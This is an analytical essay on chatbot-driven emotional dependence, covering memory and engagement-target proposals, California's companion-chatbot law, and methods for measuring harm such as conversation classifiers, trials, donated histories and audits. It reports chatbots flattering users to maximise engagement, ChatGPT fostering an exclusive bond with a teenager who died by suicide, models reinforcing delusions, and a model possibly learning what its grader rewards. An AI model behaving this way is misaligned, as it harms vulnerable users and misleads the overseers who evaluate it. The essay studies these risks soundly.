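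Even well-written prompts have drawbacks. Users start to skip them when they appear too often, and the person a user contacts may be busy or unhelpful. In the experiments, people who had wanted a human partner received less emotional support from the stranger than they expected.

### Memory and engagement targets

The next proposal is to limit what a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next. Shi and colleagues argue that memory makes the chatbot feel familiar and so speeds up attachment. They cite a book by the sociologist Sherry Turkle and a study of people's attachment to gendered technology for the link between personalization and attachment, which is weak support for a legal limit.

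If a chatbot forgets past conversations, a user might have to explain a bereavement again every evening. The British trial offers some evidence of how much personal information helps. When GPT-4o had a participant's background details and questionnaire answers, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. Wellbeing at follow-up was slightly higher than with a chatbot that lacked these details, though no higher than in the hobby group. The information was supplied for a single session rather than built up over months, and Luettgau and colleagues did not report whether it made people more attached.

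A strict cap would also conflict with Shi and colleagues' wish to make users aware of long-term changes, since a system that keeps no history can't detect them. A company could still count emotional conversations without letting the chatbot recall their contents. A more modest cap, which is better supported for now, would let users see and delete what the chatbot remembers about their emotional lives.

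Shi and colleagues want companies to stop using engagement targets for emotional conversations. If a company rewards longer conversations, more messages and more return visits, training may favour a chatbot that flatters users and keeps them using it. They illustrate the danger with the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to his family's testimony to the US Senate, the chatbot presented itself as knowing him better than his brother did. The case shows how harmful an exclusive bond could be, but it doesn't show that an engagement target produced that bond.

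Kirk and colleagues' results make the incentive a real concern, because the warmth setting that users found most engaging also made them most attached. Removing engagement targets would reduce usage, and perhaps the company's revenue, but would take nothing useful away from the user. It wouldn't be enough on its own, because training a model on which replies people like could produce the same behaviour even if nobody measured time spent.

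### What California's law covers

Shi and colleagues want these protections to apply to general-purpose chatbots and to deal with changes over months. Their example is California's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243*. According to Digital Policy Alert, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026.

Whether the law already covers ChatGPT depends on its definition of a companion chatbot, which is a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, along with some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers. A chatbot that helps with spreadsheets and also discusses loneliness doesn't qualify for the first exemption, because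 people don't use it only for those purposes. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims interprets the text to mean that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it. Before the law was signed, another firm, Crowell & Moring, warned that the definition might cover virtual assistants and website chatbots.

Shi and colleagues accept that the definition is fairly broad, but ask lawmakers to state explicitly that it covers general-purpose chatbots. The request makes sense because most incidental support arises in those chatbots, though it may change less in practice than the June paper implies.

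Their second criticism is stronger. The law requires a company to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referral to crisis services. When the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. Maya, as an adult, wouldn't receive these reminders. Even a child would probably never see one if they used a chatbot as much as the heaviest user in Fang's trial, who averaged less than half an hour a day.

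The law doesn't limit memory or engagement targets. An earlier draft would have stopped companies from encouraging greater use and giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but the final text contains neither rule. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have for suicidal users. They can do this without checking whether their other users are gradually confiding in people less, which is why Shi and colleagues also call for independent audits.

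## Measuring psychosocial harm before and after release

Developers commonly test a model by giving it a prompt and grading the reply. That works for a request such as how to build a weapon, where one bad answer can cause harm. Dependence builds up over many answers, each of which may be fine. Any one of the chatbot's replies to Maya in her eighth week would probably seem kind and sensible to a reviewer. If there is a problem, it is that she has spent weeks of evenings this way and has stopped ringing her friends, and the transcripts may not show that she has stopped ringing them.

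In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that harm from repeated use may not occur within any single conversation and may be impossible to detect from conversations alone. OpenAI's Jason Phang led the paper, and Fang is a co-author.

In an interview reported by AI Frontiers in May 2025, Fang suggested that future studies could benefit from benchmarks for dependency risk, loneliness and "creativity inhibition". The interview doesn't define them. Loneliness is the easiest to measure, since good questionnaires exist. Dependency risk is a forecast, so measuring it requires an early sign that predicts who will become dependent. Creativity inhibition presumably means that people get worse at producing their own ideas. Fang's trial didn't measure it, but researchers could do so by giving people a creative task without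 the chatbot, before and after some weeks of use.

Before release, a model has no ordinary users, so its developer can't measure how it affects their loneliness. The developer can test only for behaviour it suspects will lead to harm, and find out later whether it was right. Phang and colleagues list as an open question whether any measure taken from individual conversations tracks the longer-term effect on the user.

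### Conversation classifiers

The cheapest method is to have a language model read conversations and answer a narrow question about them, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. Phang and colleagues wrote 25 of these classifiers. Five look at a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or possible dependence. If one of them finds a sign, the system runs the related classifiers from the other twenty, which are more specific. Twelve of those cover the user's messages, six cover the chatbot's and two cover an exchange between them. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion. OpenAI published the prompts, so another developer could run them on test conversations before a launch and on real ones afterwards.

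The classifiers make mistakes. The team checked each one against a small set of internal examples, analysed only English conversations, and treats the results as descriptive statistics rather than a precise account of any one exchange. Errors accumulate in long conversations if one flagged message flags the whole conversation. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently of one another, would wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Talkative users could then look needier than they are. Phang and colleagues ran an adjusted analysis to address this, and in the main platform study they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

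Even perfect classifiers could mislead a developer about causes. In a preliminary run on 398,707 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. But in the 28-day trial, where the researchers decided who got voice, they found no clear evidence that voice makes people more emotional. The difference probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. A developer with only the platform data might have concluded that voice was the cause and redesigned it, with little effect.

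### Controlled trials

Random assignment avoids this self-selection, but trials are expensive and somewhat artificial. Phang and colleagues think assigning people a topic or a voice probably reduced emotional use, which is mostly voluntary.

Fang proposes that later trials include a group without AI and recruit people who are already severely lonely or depressed. The two changes would work best together. Phang and colleagues saw signs of regression to the mean in all four of the trial's outcomes, as high starting scores tended to fall and low ones tended to rise. A follow-up that enrolled only very lonely people would therefore need a group without AI to separate the chatbot's effect from an improvement that was likely anyway.

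Recruiting vulnerable people would also make a harmful effect easier to detect if it is concentrated among them. Such a study would require more care, including clinical supervision and a rule for stopping early.

Phang and colleagues suggest a third improvement, varying personalization. Participants in the trial could use ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions. A trial that switched memory off for a random half of participants would directly test the memory limit that Shi and colleagues propose.

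### Surveys joined to usage records

After a model's release, a company can study far more people than any trial can enrol. For the platform study, Phang and colleagues followed heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of the chatbot. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on a given day joined the group and stayed in it. The comparison group was a random sample of voice users. The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They also ran a pop-up survey, which 1,743 heavy users and 2,333 people from the comparison group answered (4,076 in total).

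Emotional use was very concentrated. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, the majority triggered most classifiers rarely or never. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over the whole platform would hide these users almost completely.

The survey showed smaller differences. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. Phang and colleagues had both survey answers and enough English conversations for around 400 people, and those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered more classifiers, such as those for expressing affection and seeking support. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognise in themselves.

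The team also followed heavy users for up to three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small number rose. A rising line is the study's closest match to the gradual change that Fang and co-authors want companies to watch for. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in the person's life had caused the rise.

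These data are poor evidence of how common attachment is. People chose whether to answer the survey, and it appeared only on the website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. The survey also ran only once, so it can't show whether anyone became lonelier. A developer could improve on it fairly cheaply by asking a random sample of consenting users the same short loneliness questionnaire every few months and linking the answers to their usage.

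### Donated chat histories

Outside researchers can't see a company's records, and those records usually cover only one product. In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by asking people for their own copies of their conversations. In return, participants received a playful report on their year with AI, modelled on the summaries Spotify sends its listeners. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 82 adults in the United States contributed 48,495 conversations with ChatGPT and Claude.

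Participants could delete anything they didn't want to share, and software removed names, places and contact details. A version of GPT-5 then read the user's side of the conversations and wrote a profile with three "red flags" (worrying habits) and three "green flags" (healthy ones). The researchers grouped similar flags. The largest red-flag group was over-reliance on AI to manage emotional and professional life, and 73.2% of participants had at least one flag in it.

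The prompt required three red flags from every history, however healthy, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of users rely on AI too much. About 32.5% of all the sorted red flags ended up in this one group. Dealing the flags out at random, three to a person, would have given about 69% of people at least one from it. Most of the headline figure therefore follows from the instructions. The prompt also specified a witty and "slightly ruthless" tone, which a clinician would be unlikely to use in an assessment. Participants had volunteered through social media and were mostly young and well educated.

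The group's name covers both professional and emotional reliance. A smaller category within it, patterns of using AI in place of emotional support or therapy, included 17 participants (20.7%). This category is closer to emotional dependence, but it comes from the same prompt and volunteers.

More than half of the participants (54.9%) were in both the largest red-flag group and the largest green-flag group. Fang and colleagues suggest that the labels describe different sides of intense use and don't divide people into healthy and unhealthy users. That may be true, but the overlap is weak evidence for it. Both groups were so large, with 76.8% of participants in the green-flag group, that at least 50% had to be in both, and about 56% would be expected by chance.

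A prevalence study would need a representative sample, a neutral prompt and a system with the option of returning no flags. It would also need to check the flags against participants' answers to a dependence questionnaire. Fang and colleagues call AI-Wrapped a prototype and propose adding validated classifiers.

The method is good at capturing a year of ordinary use that no researcher prompted. Existential and emotional themes were prominent for 15 of the 16 heaviest users but only 5 of the 11 lightest. Fang and colleagues think long use may turn AI from a tool into something like a thinking partner, but it may equally be that people who enjoy such conversations have more of them.

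People were also reluctant to take part because they worried about privacy and being judged, even with personal details removed and an agreement that OpenAI would not keep the data. Exporting a chat history was cumbersome or impossible, depending on the provider. If the people most attached to a chatbot are the least willing to share their conversations, donated histories will miss many of the cases that matter most.

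Researchers can also read donated conversations closely instead of counting flags. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines 12 transcripts from users of AI companions and finds that dependence may occur alongside habits such as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion and relying on it to manage one's emotions. The researchers chose these transcripts because each contained a sign of harm, so the sample can't show how often the same habits are harmless. The transcripts could still help in writing better classifiers.

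### Independent audits

Shi and colleagues want regulators to make major AI platforms carry out and publish independent audits. The audits would examine whether heavy use of AI for emotional support correlates with less human interaction, more loneliness and weaker investment in relationships across the population.

Publication would help, since companies hold most of the relevant data. But "correlates" is too weak a standard, since Fang's trial already found correlations. Phang and colleagues found that participants who socialized less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and that those who used it more tended to socialize less by the end (−0.217). An audit that surveyed users only once could not separate these two patterns.

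To separate them, auditors would have to follow the same people over time, starting before they became heavy users, and ask about contact with friends and family as well as about the chatbot. They would also need some random variation in what people receive. A company could, for instance, randomly choose half of a group of volunteers to get a chatbot with a more reserved personality several months before the rest. Phang and colleagues say that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. The results would then describe only people willing to join, but they still seem much more useful than another correlation.

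Averaging over the whole population could also hide the harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose they all became lonelier by one standard deviation and nobody else changed. The average would move by 0.0015 standard deviations, and a simple comparison would need about 7 million people in each group to detect it reliably. With a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people. Auditors should therefore make heavy and attached users a much larger share of their sample than they are of the population.

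An evaluation published in August 2026 by Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, shows that outsiders can get useful access to AI companies' information. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about how real people discuss mental health with their chatbots, and Transluce published its data and a template of its agreements with the companies. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of these conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. The evaluation doesn't answer Shi and colleagues' question, because it covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, and simulated users have no real friendships that could weaken.

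### What OpenAI tests now

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety testing for future models. The company distinguishes healthy engagement from patterns such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It reported three results for an updated version of GPT-5, each obtained with a different method.

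| Method | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | August version of GPT-5 | Compliant replies rose from 50% to 97% |
| Clinicians' ratings of replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Estimate from recent real conversations | August version of GPT-5 | About 80% fewer non-compliant replies |

The first result is the most striking and needs the most caution. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version's low score partly reflects how the cases were chosen. OpenAI also uses the same guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what the grader scores highly. The clinicians' ratings are a better check. They show a smaller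 improvement, although the comparison is with an older model, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics.

All three results are about the chatbot's replies. OpenAI gives an example in which a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The chatbot says it wants to add to what people give the user, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it easier. This is close to what Fang and co-authors recommend, though the chatbot also offers to be there "anytime". A grader could reasonably pass the reply, but the test doesn't measure whether someone who reads replies like it every night eventually calls a friend.

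At the same time, OpenAI updated the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, to make explicit that they should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The *Model Spec* (2025) also acknowledges that model behaviour alone can't deal with every risk. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This partly meets Shi and colleagues' demand on engagement targets, but OpenAI decides which time counts as beneficial.

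OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

The tests have moved beyond single answers and emergencies. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced updates for risks that emerge gradually, through subtle or changing cues. In September, the company released a public benchmark it had developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies, and that the new one also covers topics such as everyday stress and difficult relationships. The safety reports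 for two October releases, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list this benchmark alongside tests with adversarial simulated users.

It's harder to say how much of this is due to Fang. OpenAI states that its guidelines on emotional reliance build on "our prior work", which could well include the research with MIT, but the announcement doesn't mention Fang or the trial. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside the company, had already promised more evaluations of emotional impact and more social science research, with the findings to inform the Model Spec. The documents show only that OpenAI took part in Fang's research and later adopted tests with similar aims.

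The October 2025 test covers something like Fang's dependency risk, but it measures the chatbot's replies. The announcement doesn't report measuring users' loneliness or creativity. OpenAI could start with loneliness, since it already has a way to estimate how many users seem unusually attached. It could invite some of these users and a comparison group to answer the trial's eight loneliness questions now and six months later.
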